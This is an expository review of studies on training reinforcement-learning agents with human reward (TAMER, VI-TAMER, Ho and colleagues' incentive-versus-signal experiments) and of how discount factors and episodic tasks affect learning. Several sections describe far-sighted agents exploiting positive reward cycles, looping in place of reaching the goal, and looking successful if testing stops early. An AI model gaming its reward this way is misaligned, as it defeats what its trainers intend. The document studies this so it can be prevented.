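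In the mountain-car task, the agent acts roughly every 0.15 seconds, so it has usually moved on by the time the trainer responds. TAMER therefore divides the reward from each key press among the recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one. In the grid world of the later experiments, a step lasted about 0.8 seconds, and the software treated all delays between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds as equally likely. If a trainer presses the positive key 0.3 seconds after a step begins, a delay of up to 0.3 seconds would mean the trainer was responding to the current action, and a longer delay would mean the previous one. The current action therefore gets 0.6 of the reward and the previous one gets 0.4.

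Each action's label is the total of its shares of reward. A standard regression method learns to predict this label from the state and the action, producing the reward model, R̂(s, a). The model gives recent feedback more weight because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves. It can also make predictions for situations the agent has never encountered.

Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward in its current state. It needs no separate method for trying new actions, because when a trainer keeps punishing a bad action, that action's predicted reward eventually falls below another's, and the agent tries the other action.

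Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best programs that learned without a trainer showed no learning for at least their first 100 games, though they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game.

However, TAMER depends on the trainer's foresight. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from ordinary reward, which covers only the current step. If Fido's owner rewarded him only for entering the house, a TAMER agent in his place would have nothing to guide it through the garden. The trainer has to teach the route step by step, which Knox and Stone describe as micromanaging the agent.

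### Adding a planner

VI-TAMER learns the reward model in the same way but chooses actions differently. "VI" stands for value iteration, a standard planning method. The program keeps a value V(s) for every state and repeatedly recalculates it:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of R̂(s, a) + γV(s′).

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. These updates spread a high predicted reward in one state to the values of the states that lead to it, then to the states before those. The agent takes the action with the largest R̂(s, a) + γV(s′). At γ = 0 the second term disappears and the agent chooses exactly as TAMER would. A higher γ makes it plan further ahead with the same model.

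To plan ahead, an agent must know where each action leads, so Knox and Stone gave theirs a map of the grid. The agent updated the value of every state about 40 times per step, which was fast enough for it to act almost optimally under the new model within a few steps of any change in the reward model. If such an agent fails at its task, the cause is probably the quantity it maximizes, since it maximizes that quantity well.

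Later papers don't always distinguish between the two names. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, describes a "TAMER" agent as maximizing accumulated, discounted reward, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether an agent is short-sighted.

Earlier projects used low discount factors but paid them so little attention that Knox and Stone had to email the researchers behind three of the projects to find out the values. Knox and Stone suspected that positive reward cycles explained the low values, because a designer who tried a high discount factor would have seen the agent avoid its goal.

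### Old feedback, new discount factors

For their first test, Knox and Stone reused feedback from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on the mountain-car task. They fitted one reward model to each person's feedback and then kept the models fixed. A new agent learned from each model at 15 different discount factors, using a version of Sarsa that also looked ahead up to three steps. It made 4,000 attempts to drive the car to the top of the hill. The program stopped any attempt that reached 400 steps, and the researchers measured performance over the last 500 attempts.

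At γ = 1, the car failed to reach the top before the cut-off with all 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. The same happened with 18 of them at γ = 0.99. Yet for every model, the predicted reward per attempt was higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, and at intermediate values it tended to rise as performance fell. When the researchers watched the agents for five of the models at γ = 1, each one kept driving through roughly the same circuit of states until time ran out.

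At γ = 1, most of these agents performed well for a while, then quickly dropped to the worst possible score, so an engineer who ended the test early could have recorded a success.

The result at γ = 1 doesn't depend much on the learning algorithm, because repeating a sequence with a net gain is one of the best policies for that reward model if the sequence can go on forever. For γ between 0 and 1, a better algorithm might have found a different policy.

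The models may not accurately represent what trainers would do with a far-sighted agent, because these 19 people had taught short-sighted agents and never had the chance to stop rewarding a car that was going round in circles. The models also learned nothing from a trainer's silence, which may have made cycles more likely. The test shows what happens when a designer gives a far-sighted agent feedback meant for a short-sighted one. To see whether trainers could prevent the problem, the researchers needed people to train far-sighted agents directly.

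### Far-sighted agents with live trainers

Knox and Stone used a grid of 30 squares with walls, in which a simulated robot, "Kermitbot", had to find water. The shortest route took 19 moves. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and randomly assigned each one to an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Trainers first steered the robot themselves and had a practice session. They could give reward however they chose, and those whose robots finished in the better half earned 25% more. Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

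After the researchers removed incomplete records and people who gave almost no feedback, 42 trainers remained. Success fell as γ rose. All ten agents reached the water five times at γ = 0, compared with seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9 and one of seven at 1. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if γ had no effect, was 0.4444 for γ = 0 against 0.7, 0.0325 against 0.9 and 0.0006 against 1. The small loss at 0.7 could therefore easily be chance.

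The researchers then searched each trainer's final reward model for a sequence of moves that returned to the same square with a net gain. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models, or 83.3%. (The same team's later publications also print 86.6% and 66.7% for this result, but neither matches the count.)

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Reward models with a positive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
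| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 5 |

All ten trainers at γ = 0 created a cycle, but their agents all succeeded because they were too short-sighted to exploit it. At γ = 1, six of the seven agents reached the water fewer than five times, but only five of the final models contained a cycle. The sixth agent may have encountered a cycle earlier in the session, since the models changed as people trained, or it may have failed for another reason.

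At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly positive reward, and at 0.7 five of eight did, but at γ of 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 wrote that the robot barely responded to reward and that only the punishment key worked. Because Knox and Stone assigned people to agents at random, this shift is good evidence that trainers were adapting to how the agents behaved. Among trainers whose agents reached the water at least once, high γ was even more strongly linked to negative feedback, probably because agents with a high γ rarely reached the water when their trainers gave mostly positive reward.

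Within each group, every agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any agent that did. The ratio at which agents began to fail dropped as γ rose. These results make sense if the trainers' generosity was keeping agents from finishing, but would be strange if positive reward simply meant that an agent was doing well.

Half of the trainers who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive cycle, because the agent can gain by circling a few squares even when the total reward is negative. All seven trainers who avoided positive cycles gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for every unit of negative reward. Knox and Stone suspected that feedback without any positive cycle might be very unnatural for people to give, so they looked for a way to change the agent's task instead.

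### Making the goal lead back to the start

One possible change is to make every reward negative, so that the agent always gains by finishing sooner. Knox and Stone rejected this because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. If the task can also end in failure, the agent might rush to fail, and the trainer would have no way to tell it which ending was better. Another possible change, which they didn't test, is to keep giving the agent a positive reward after it finishes.

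The task was made continuing, so the agent no longer loses all future reward by finishing. Nothing changes for the trainer, who still sees the robot go back to the start after it reaches the water.

The mathematical case for this is that adding the same amount c to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task. Every state gains c / (1 − γ), a result that Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, also use. In an episodic task that ends after T more steps, the extra reward is worth only

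c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ),

which grows with T. With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that finishes in 19 steps gains about 8.7 from the extra reward, while one that never finishes gains 50. Generous feedback therefore pays an agent to stay out of the goal in the episodic task, but not in the continuing one.

Real trainers praise some steps and ignore others, so the proof covers only the extra reward they give equally to every action. Whether the remedy works for uneven praise depends on how much reward the agent gets on each route.

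Suppose that whenever Fido enters the house, his owner takes him straight back to the start of the path, and that he still earns 1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back. Walking the path again and again earns him 1 on every step, which is worth 1 / (1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9. Stepping back and forth at the door is still a positive reward cycle worth 4.7, but the full walk is now worth more, so he goes in.

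Uneven feedback can bring the problem back. If the path takes 19 steps and his owner rewards only the last five, he averages about 0.26 per step on a full walk, while shuffling at the door still earns 0.5. At γ = 0.99, going in and repeating the walk is worth about 25 and shuffling is worth 49.7, so he stays outside even though the task is continuing. The remedy works only if the route through the goal brings in more reward over time than any shorter loop. A trainer who praises good steps throughout the route can meet this condition without thinking about it, and the next experiment tested whether people do.

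### Training in the continuing task

In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone first repeated the grid experiment with 107 new trainers and the continuing version of the task. At γ = 0.99, where few trainers had succeeded in the episodic task, 19 of 23 agents reached the water five times within 300 steps. This was the highest success rate of any group, though not significantly different from the rates at γ = 0, 0.7 and 0.9. They describe this result as the first known case of people successfully training a far-sighted agent by live reward.

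At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 agents succeeded. The researchers had expected a poor result because, in a task that never ends, undiscounted rewards can add up to infinity for many policies, leaving the agent no sensible way to compare them.

The link between generous reward and failure also disappeared. For γ up to 0.9, agents that did better had received a higher proportion of positive reward, as one would expect if trainers were rewarding good work. At 0.99 and 1, the relationship was also positive but too weak to rule out chance.

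Comparing this experiment with the episodic one requires care because the two used different groups of trainers at different times. Knox and Stone removed this problem in a later experiment, where they added a pit to the grid and randomly assigned people to the episodic or continuing version.

### What far-sighted agents learned about the goal

If short-sighted agents do about as well, a designer needs another reason to prefer a far-sighted one. Knox and Stone thought that planning ahead might let an agent learn where the goal is, not just which steps the trainer likes. They tested this on agents that had already reached the water five times in the continuing task.

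In the first test, each agent started from ten squares away from the shortest path, some of which it may never have visited. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water within 100 steps from all ten. Agents with lower discount factors succeeded less often. The groups may have visited different parts of the grid during training, which could confound this comparison. An agent could also pass the test by returning to the path it had been rewarded for following, without having learned anything about the water itself.

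In a harder test, the researchers blocked the path two squares before the water, so the agents needed a route that their trainers had not taught them.

| Discount factor γ | Trainers | Agents that reached the water five times | Of these, reached it after the path was blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

No agent with γ below 0.9 found a way round. Just under half did at γ = 0.99, so planning ahead helped a lot but was far from reliable. The feedback itself may have limited the agents. Some trainers said they had roughly followed a strategy of giving +1 for every step along the right path and −1 for every other step. Such rewards contain information only about the path. An agent can learn about the goal only if the rewards also contain information about it, for instance because the trainer pressed the key more often as the robot reached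 the water.

### When the agent mostly updates nearby states

VI-TAMER can update all 30 squares many times per step, but a real-world robot has far too many possible states for that. Most practical algorithms, including Q-learning and Sarsa, concentrate their updates on states near the agent's current one. To see whether the continuing version would still work with updates like these, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER. It searches possible 40-step routes from the agent's position, using a method developed for Go-playing programs, and updates the values along those routes.

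With γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, this variant did much worse than VI-TAMER. A significantly smaller share of its agents reached the water ten times (p = 0.0001), and the median time to the first visit was 250 steps, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER.

The researchers' explanation again involves positive reward. Every action in every state starts with a value of 0. Because trainers mostly give positive reward, the values of states near the agent soon rise above 0, while distant states that the search has not reached stay at 0. Familiar squares then look better than unexplored ones, so the agent stays among them and updates their values even more. The trainer can't correct this by praising the final steps towards the water if the agent never gets close enough to take them. In maps of the learned values, many squares far from the agent were still at 0, which supports this explanation.

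The variant also made fewer updates, a median of 589 per step compared with VI-TAMER's 4,800. The researchers doubted this mattered much, because the number of possible routes grows fourfold with each extra move, so even four times as many updates would have extended the complete part of the search by less than one move. They did not test a faster version.

Starting with very high values would make unexplored squares attractive, but the agent would then try everything, including actions the trainer had just punished. Knox and Stone suggested a milder approach of starting the reward model near the average reward.

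Research on programmed reward gives this suggestion some support. Naik and colleagues found that adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task makes standard learning methods perform much worse, even though the best policy stays the same. In one of their examples, three states have values of about 101, 99 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A learner whose estimates start at 0 has to raise them most of the way to 100 before it can reliably tell the states apart. Subtracting the average reward from every reward changes these values to roughly 1, −1 and 0. The researchers found that agents that did this learned faster and were unaffected by the added constant. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that the method improved or maintained the performance of every algorithm tested on simulated robots and Atari games.

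With human reward, the same subtraction should make an unexplored square look average instead of poor, which might lead the agent to explore. Neither of these papers used human trainers, so this is a guess. The method would also be risky in an episodic task, where subtracting a constant from every reward can change the best policy.

Knox and Stone found a similar limit when they turned the mountain-car task into a continuing one and reused the 19 reward models. Agents did significantly better than in the original task at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards. At γ = 0.99, the car reached the top about 153 steps sooner on average. But performance in the continuing task was best at 0.7 and worsened steadily at higher discount factors, becoming especially poor above 0.9. For algorithms that concentrate on nearby states, making the task continuing reduced the problem but did not remove it.

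### A pit near the start

The grid task may have helped trainers in the episodic version because an episode ended only when the agent reached the water. Even a trainer who punished everything would give a far-sighted agent a reason to get there quickly. Many real tasks can also end in failure, often sooner than in success, as when a car crashes before it reaches its destination. Knox and Stone therefore added a black pit closer to the start than the water. In the episodic version, a trainer who punished everything would now probably drive the agent into the pit, the quickest way to stop the punishment.

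Trainers were randomly assigned to the episodic or the continuing task and to VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER, with γ = 0.99 in all four groups. After unusable records were removed, each group had 14 to 16 trainers. The table gives p-values for the three measures.

| Comparison | Who did better | Reached the water ten times | Episodes finished | Steps to first reach the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-TAMER, continuing or episodic | Continuing | <0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.0128 |
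| Continuing task, VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER | VI-TAMER | 0.2635 | 0.0574 | 0.0257 |
| Episodic task, VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER | aVI-TAMER | 0.0365 | 0.0615 | 0.5222 |
| aVI-TAMER, continuing or episodic | Mixed | 0.4401 | 0.5823 | 0.4593 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the continuing version, because the only planned difference between the groups was whether reward still counted after the agent reached the water or the pit. Continuing tasks clearly help an agent that plans well. The two versions of aVI-TAMER did not differ reliably, and the pit did not widen the gap between them as the researchers had expected.

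In the episodic task, more agents reached the water ten times with aVI-TAMER than with VI-TAMER, although aVI-TAMER was worse at maximizing reward. Knox and Stone suggest that it was less likely to find the positive reward cycles and so less likely to get stuck in them. When avoiding the goal earns the most reward, an agent that is worse at earning reward may do more of what its trainer wants. But only one of the three comparisons was significant, the groups were small, and the researchers didn't check whether the more successful agents had missed cycles that VI-TAMER found. The result fits the earlier experiments, but is much less certain than the finding that VI-TAMER did better in the continuing version of the task.

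The pit may also have made training easier for aVI-TAMER. Agents could reach it early and learn about the squares around it, which may then have helped them explore as far as the water. This makes it difficult to compare the results from this grid with those from the grid without a pit.

### What Knox and Stone recommend

Knox and Stone concluded that if a trainer might teach a task with a goal, the agent should either use a low discount factor or treat the task as continuing, even when it naturally ends. For applications at the time, they recommended the low discount factor, because practical algorithms mostly update nearby states and treating the task as continuing did not solve the problem for such algorithms. They thought far-sighted agents in continuing tasks were the better direction for research, since these agents could learn about the goal and might find better routes than their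 trainers knew.

They also warn that changing the interface, the number assigned to each key, the instructions to trainers or the task might change the results. The live experiments all used variations of one small grid, and their trainers didn't know how the agent would use the reward. Trainers who knew that the agent was adding up every key press might have trained it quite differently.

In their first report on the problem, Knox and Stone questioned the word "reward". They wrote that if γ = 0 proved best in general for learning from people, researchers might need another name for this feedback, because it would not be working like reward in the usual sense.

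## Whether trainers mean rewards as incentives or as signals

Knox and Stone's doubt about the word "reward" raises the question of how trainers expect a learner to interpret a reward. Ho and colleagues use the example of Alex, a two-year-old whose parents give him a hug and some candy for using the toilet. The parents may expect him to use it again because he wants more candy, which would make the candy an incentive. Or they may expect him to realise that he did the right thing, which would make it a signal.

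Ho's master's thesis, *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, gives two reasons to expect trainers to mean rewards as incentives. People seek pleasure and avoid pain, so they may assume that a learner does too. They are also used to predicting what someone will do from what that person wants, and choosing an incentive is a simple use of that skill.

The argument for signals is partly that what the learner picks up can outlast the trainer's presence. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, describe a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares only to earn praise, she will stop once he is gone, but if she takes the praise as information that sharing is worthwhile, she has a reason to continue. Incentives also demand more of the trainer, who has to punish every backward step that would let the learner earn the same reward again. These points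 explain why learners would do well to treat praise as a signal, but they don't show that trainers count on them to do so.

### Two formal learners

To test this, Ho and colleagues described two learners that would respond differently to the same feedback. A *reward-maximizing learner* treats the trainer's feedback as reward and, in every state, takes the action that can lead to the highest discounted return. Sophie's Q-learning algorithm and VI-TAMER both work towards this goal.

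An *action-signaling learner* treats feedback as evidence about which action the trainer thinks correct. It assumes that the trainer has a target policy, π*, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which policy that is:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₀ | s₀, a₀, π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × …

Here f₀ is the trainer's feedback for action a₀ in state s₀, and so on. P(π*) is the probability the learner gave a policy of being the target before any feedback. Each later factor is the probability of the trainer's response if that policy were the target. In Ho and colleagues' version, feedback runs from −1 to 1, and a response of f has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was right and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) if it was wrong. Praise counts as 0.5, so it is about 2.7 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. A biscuit counts as 1, so it is about 7.4 times as likely. A response of zero is equally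 likely in both cases, so the learner draws no conclusion from it.

Suppose a dog of this kind stands next to the door and can go in, go back along the path or step into the garden. At first it gives each action a one in three chance of being correct. If its owner praises it for going in, the chance it gives that action rises to 58%, and praise a second time raises it to 79%. Praise for an earlier step on the path also makes the dog more confident that the step was correct, but the dog isn't trying to collect praise, so it has no reason to go back for more.

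### Why a loop can separate the two

If a trainer is teaching only one action, such as pressing a lever, the two hypotheses predict the same feedback. They also coincide at γ = 0, because both learners then prefer the actions that the trainer rewards.

The difference between incentives and signals matters when a far-sighted learner can return to a place it has already been. Rewarding every correct step informs an action-signaling learner well, even if it creates a positive reward cycle, but it can be disastrous for a reward-maximizing learner. Ho and colleagues prove that if a fixed pattern of feedback makes some loop worth more than the target behaviour, a reward-maximizing learner will not settle on the target, because it settles on whatever earns the most reward.

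Trainers who mean rewards as incentives should avoid positive reward cycles, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but trainers who mean rewards as signals have no reason to. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for these cycles in people's feedback to find out how people mean their rewards.

### Feedback for single steps

The garden was a grid of three tiles by three. The dog started in the bottom left corner and was supposed to go up two tiles and then right two tiles into the house, avoiding the four garden tiles at the bottom right. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, which together covered every possible move. After each move, the participants set a slider between a mild shock (−1) and a few treats (1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between.

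The researchers chose one loop in advance. The dog goes up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left, back to the start. A trainer who gives 1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one would give this loop a total of 2, because leaving the garden counts as correct. People's feedback for the six steps totaled 1.20 on average.

People may have thought that a shock outweighed several biscuits, in which case the dog would not enjoy the loop. The researchers therefore asked them afterwards how a dog would feel about various mixtures of feedback. For example, 35 of the 39 said that it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. Based on these answers, 36 people had created at least one loop that they thought the dog would like. The researchers didn't need the answers for the short loops back and forth along the path, because they counted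 these only when both steps earned a reward. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same data, also gives the figure 36 of 39, but for the number of people whose feedback for the six-step loop had a positive total.

The researchers also computed which behaviour would earn the most reward under each person's feedback. At γ = 0.99, it was looping rather than walking home for 38 of the 39 people.

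These loops did not depend on a general bias toward positive reward. The average response across all moves was −0.03, so people gave about as much punishment as reward. Most of the 24 moves were wrong, which partly explains the balance, but the result also shows that a trainer can punish often and still leave a loop with net positive reward.

Some people's feedback did not look like a signal about the correct action. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by their pattern of responses, one group of 15 rewarded right moves and punished wrong ones. Another group of 16 punished steps into the garden and rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could earn praise from them in both directions. The researchers had not predicted this pattern from either hypothesis. They suggest that these trainers wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching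 it the whole route, or assumed that it could tell path from garden. The instructions may also have encouraged the pattern, since they included staying on the path as a goal along with reaching the house. Some rewards that look like rewards for progress may therefore be rewards for obeying the rule to stay on the path.

The slider mixed physical feedback, such as biscuits, with verbal feedback, such as praise, and people might have thought of only one of these as a signal. In a follow-up, 40 people used a scale with only physical labels (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and another 40 used one with only degrees of scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group produced a loop that they thought the dog would like. People evidently gave biscuits in much the same way as praise.

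### A dog that improves

Judging isolated moves by 24 dogs leaves out most of what happens in training. An owner who means rewards as incentives might reward every step at first and then phase out the early rewards, so a reward loop at the beginning would be weak evidence against incentives. In the next experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight "days" of up to six steps each. Whatever feedback it received, the dog followed a script, improving for five days and then doing everything right for two. On the last day, it walked the six-step loop.

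Trainers believed the dog was responding to them and tracked its ability closely. Each day they gave slightly smaller rewards for the correct steps before the last one, but on the final day they still gave about 0.65 for each. Ho, Littman and colleagues describe some trainers as trying to "wean" the dog off rewards. The average reward for the loop was 0.67, and the researchers report that the total reward for it was positive for 24 of the 37 trainers.

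Most of the reward for the loop disappeared after a longer run of good behaviour. Another 41 people trained a dog that did everything right for seven days before walking the loop. The dog received an average of 0.19 for the loop, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.55, so the true average may have been zero. The rewards for early steps had fallen but were still around 0.43. Ho and colleagues tested only this loop, so other loops may still have produced a positive total reward.

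Some of this reduction looks like a trainer removing an incentive that is no longer needed. But people also gave less for the final step into the house, and a trainer who wanted to stop the dog from looping would have kept that reward high while cutting the earlier ones. Reducing all the rewards looks more like what Cobot's users did when they stopped praising behaviour that already suited them. A trainer who means praise as a signal can safely stop giving it, because an action-signaling learner keeps what it has learned when the feedback stops.

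### Learners that respond to feedback

A scripted dog can't exploit a reward cycle, so its trainers never saw the consequences of their feedback. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three studies with learners that responded to feedback. Each study had 180 people, 30 for each of six learners. The learner had ten days of at most ten steps each, and a day ended early if the learner reached the goal. After every step, the trainer chose one of five responses.

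Four of the learners maximized reward. Two of these used a form of Q-learning, learning by trial and error which actions earned reward, and two knew the layout of the grid and planned ahead. One learner of each kind initially assumed that untried actions were worth nothing, and the other assumed they were worth a lot. The remaining two were action-signaling learners. One considered all 2,592 possible policies equally likely. The other considered only the 398 that would be best if each tile had a fixed reward of 1, 0 or −1.

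Before recruiting anyone, the researchers used simulated trainers to check that all six learners could master the task. One gave a high reward for entering the house, punished steps backward or into the garden, and taught all six learners. Another rewarded each correct step and worked well mainly with the action-signaling learners. A person who used incentives competently would therefore have succeeded with any of the six.

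In the first of the three studies, where the dog took a random action 20% of the time, most learners learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated rewards as signals about their actions reliably went into the house, while the others went back for more reward. The same difference appeared in a study without random actions and in one where the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without getting mud on the carpet. Learners that planned ahead were better at maximizing reward but did worse at the task than those that learned by trial and error, much as VI-TAMER did worse than its weaker variant in Knox and Stone's episodic grid.

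The researchers then checked whether people had cut the rewards the learners were exploiting. They compared the average reward for the first three correct steps and found no sign that reward-maximizing learners received less. In the first study, the dogs that planned ahead received slightly more than those that did not. In the second, people with reward-maximizing dogs gave larger rewards for the steps nearer the house.

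Ho and colleagues conclude that people keep using feedback to communicate even when it isn't working, but their measure covers only the rewards for correct steps. An owner can also break a loop by punishing the steps back, and the analysis doesn't show whether people punished these more harshly. If they did, it didn't stop the dogs from looping.

### From loops to intentions

These experiments are strong evidence that people's feedback fails as an incentive for a far-sighted learner. They do not establish that people never meant it as an incentive, because people can design incentives badly. Randløv and Alstrøm knew their algorithm would maximize the reward formula they wrote, and their bicycle still rode in circles. Ho and colleagues themselves call positive reward cycles a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

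The questions about what a dog would like don't settle this. Someone may know that four praises outweigh two scoldings without noticing that the dog can collect them by walking in a circle. This kind of oversight seems likely, since *Social is special* describes avoiding such loops as hard work that gets harder as the task grows. The paper uses this difficulty to argue that people don't naturally teach with incentives, but people who tried to would face it too.

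The studies with responsive learners are better evidence because people could watch the loop happen. But someone who sees a dog turn back at the door may not know why it did. An owner who thinks the dog has forgotten the route might praise the next correct step more warmly. The loop also never went on for long, because the learner returned to the start after ten steps at most, and the whole training lasted no more than 100 steps.

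Habit could produce the same results. People who have trained dogs or raised children may praise good steps because this has worked before, without any view about how the learner uses the praise. It may have worked for reasons missing from the virtual garden, where learners got no rewards except the trainer's. A real dog gets tired and may want to be indoors. Ho and colleagues point out that people manage to teach children and dogs even though both are good at maximizing rewards, which suggests to them that children and dogs may read feedback as communication. Tiredness or a wish to go inside would also explain why the teaching works. Ho and colleagues leave open whether parents create loops that real children exploit.

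All of these studies used the same nine tiles, and the trainers knew that the dogs and the boy were virtual. Using one small map let the researchers change a single feature at a time, but the results give little idea of how often people would create loops in a bigger task with several good routes.

### Short-sighted incentives

The loops could also arise if people mean rewards as incentives but assume that the learner cares only about the next reward. They would then reward each correct step, just as someone sending signals would, and would not worry about loops.

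The question about two scoldings and four praises gives some evidence against this. If the scoldings come first and each response counts as one time step, the mixture has positive value only when γ² + γ⁴ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.79. Most people therefore thought that a dog would put up with some scolding for later praise. But they were judging whether a dog would like a given mix of feedback, and they may not have thought about feedback the same way while training.

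*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2019 article, tested a wider range of learners. In it, 791 people trained virtual dogs in a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. Each dog started next to the door, and the trainer had 40 steps to teach it to head for the door from every tile. Since a dog that goes straight to the door never visits the other tiles, the trainer first had to teach it to move away from the door and then teach it to return.

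Every trainer could see the dog's current action-values and plan. For half of the groups, the display also showed how both would change as the trainer moved the slider, before the trainer committed to a response.

| Learner | Dogs trained successfully, with preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% |
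| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% |
| Action-signaling, adds up feedback | 30% | 33% |
| Action-signaling, averages feedback | 27% | 26% |

People did best with the most short-sighted dogs, as they had in Knox and Stone's grid. Surprisingly, they did poorly with the action-signaling dogs, which had been the easy ones to train in the garden. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a learner will be predictable and easy to control with immediate reward.

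The two kinds of learner are less distinct than they seem. The action-signaling dog that averages feedback is mathematically a Q-learner with γ = 0, and it differs from the most successful dog only in how quickly new rewards change its estimates. In the most successful dog, the latest reward makes up 90% of the new estimate, while the averaging dog gives every past reward for an action equal weight. This difference matters a lot in this task because the trainer has to reward steps away from the door and later undo the effect.

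This also limits what the experiment can show about signals. A trainer who honestly signals the correct action will praise the dog for going through the door, and the dog will never learn about the other tiles. To succeed, the trainer has to give misleading signals first. An action-signaling learner is poorly suited to that strategy, so its low scores don't show that people avoid using feedback as signals in tasks where praising the correct action is also useful.

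If people teach a short-sighted reward-maximizer well, and a learner that treats rewards as signals learns in nearly the same way, then good results with either learner can't show which one the trainer had in mind. The garden experiments are evidence against the idea that trainers mean rewards as incentives for a far-sighted learner, but they don't rule out incentives for a short-sighted one.

The live preview showed trainers how their next response would change the dog's values and plan. It did not raise the success rate, although successful trainers needed slightly fewer steps. This is only limited evidence against the idea that people simply fail to foresee the effects of their rewards, because a loop depends on the whole pattern of rewards and the preview covered only the next response.

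### Evidence from outside the garden

If people use feedback as a message, they should adapt it to what the learner already seems to know. Sarin and Cushman (2023) tested this with 243 people in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*. The learner had to find one valuable object among 64, which differed in six features such as colour and shape. The teacher knew which object it was but could only rate each choice on a five-point scale from very bad to very good.

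The researchers scripted the first few choices. On the third trial, every learner picked an object with the right shape and colour. On the fourth, every learner picked one with a different pair of correct features.

| What the learner did on the fourth trial | Average feedback (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Kept the shape, which it had got right twice, and found the right pattern | −0.27 |
| Kept the colour, which it had got right once, and found the right pattern | −0.93 |
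| Dropped both and found the right pattern and tone | −1.32 |

All three objects were worth the same and equally close to the target, so an incentive based on the choice's worth or its distance from the target should have been the same for all three. Sarin and Cushman think that teachers were trying to establish common ground by confirming what the learner had already shown it knew. This supports the view that feedback is a message, without relying on a failure to notice a loop. It also means that a teacher's reward is not the fixed function of state and action that the usual arithmetic of cycles assumes.

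People also seem to treat punishment at least partly as a signal. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) report that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and sometimes prefer it. If punishment were only an incentive, removing the harm should remove most of its effect. They also found that people expect a punishment to teach more when its message is easier to work out. But these findings concern people's expectations about punishment, whereas positive reward cycles depend on how trainers use praise.

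*Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* treats the decision to punish as depending partly on what observers will conclude about the punisher's values, and *What people learn from punishment* models how observers infer an authority's motives. Both fit the idea that punishment communicates something, but they deal with what observers learn about the punisher rather than what a learner is told about the next step.

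A trainer can use rewards as both incentives and signals, and Ho and colleagues accept that people may often do so. They note that a biscuit could hardly mean "wrong" or a shock "right", so feedback probably works as a signal partly because it is pleasant or unpleasant in itself.

### Why some trainers seemed to adjust

People in the garden studies kept rewarding a dog that was exploiting them. Knox and Stone's trainers appear to have behaved differently, since most who trained far-sighted robots gave more punishment than reward. If people can adjust to a reward-maximizing agent, that would count against the idea that they can use feedback only as a signal.

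Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Knox and Stone compared total positive reward with total negative reward, while Ho and colleagues compared the average reward for particular correct steps. Suppose a trainer always gives 1 for a right step and −1 for a wrong one. A robot that takes eight right steps and two wrong ones gets mostly positive reward, and a robot that takes three right steps and seven wrong ones gets mostly negative reward, even though the trainer's rule is the same. Random assignment shows that far-sighted agents caused the shift in Knox and Stone's experiment, but people may have been applying the same standard to worse behaviour.

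The designs also differed in ways that could affect how willing people were to adjust.

| | Knox and Stone | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Simulated robot | Virtual dog or child |
| Ways to respond | Two keys, at any time | Five labeled choices, after every step |
| Longest run before a restart | 300 steps | 10 steps |
| What the trainer had to teach | Find the water | Follow the path and reach the goal |
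| Measure of adjustment | Balance of all reward | Reward for the first three correct steps |

The most important difference is probably the length of the runs. A robot could circle in front of Knox and Stone's trainers until the session ended, so they had time to see that praise was not working. A dog in the garden went back to the start after ten steps and set off correctly again, which may have looked like progress. It also stayed on the path, so its trainer had succeeded at half of the task and had something to praise.

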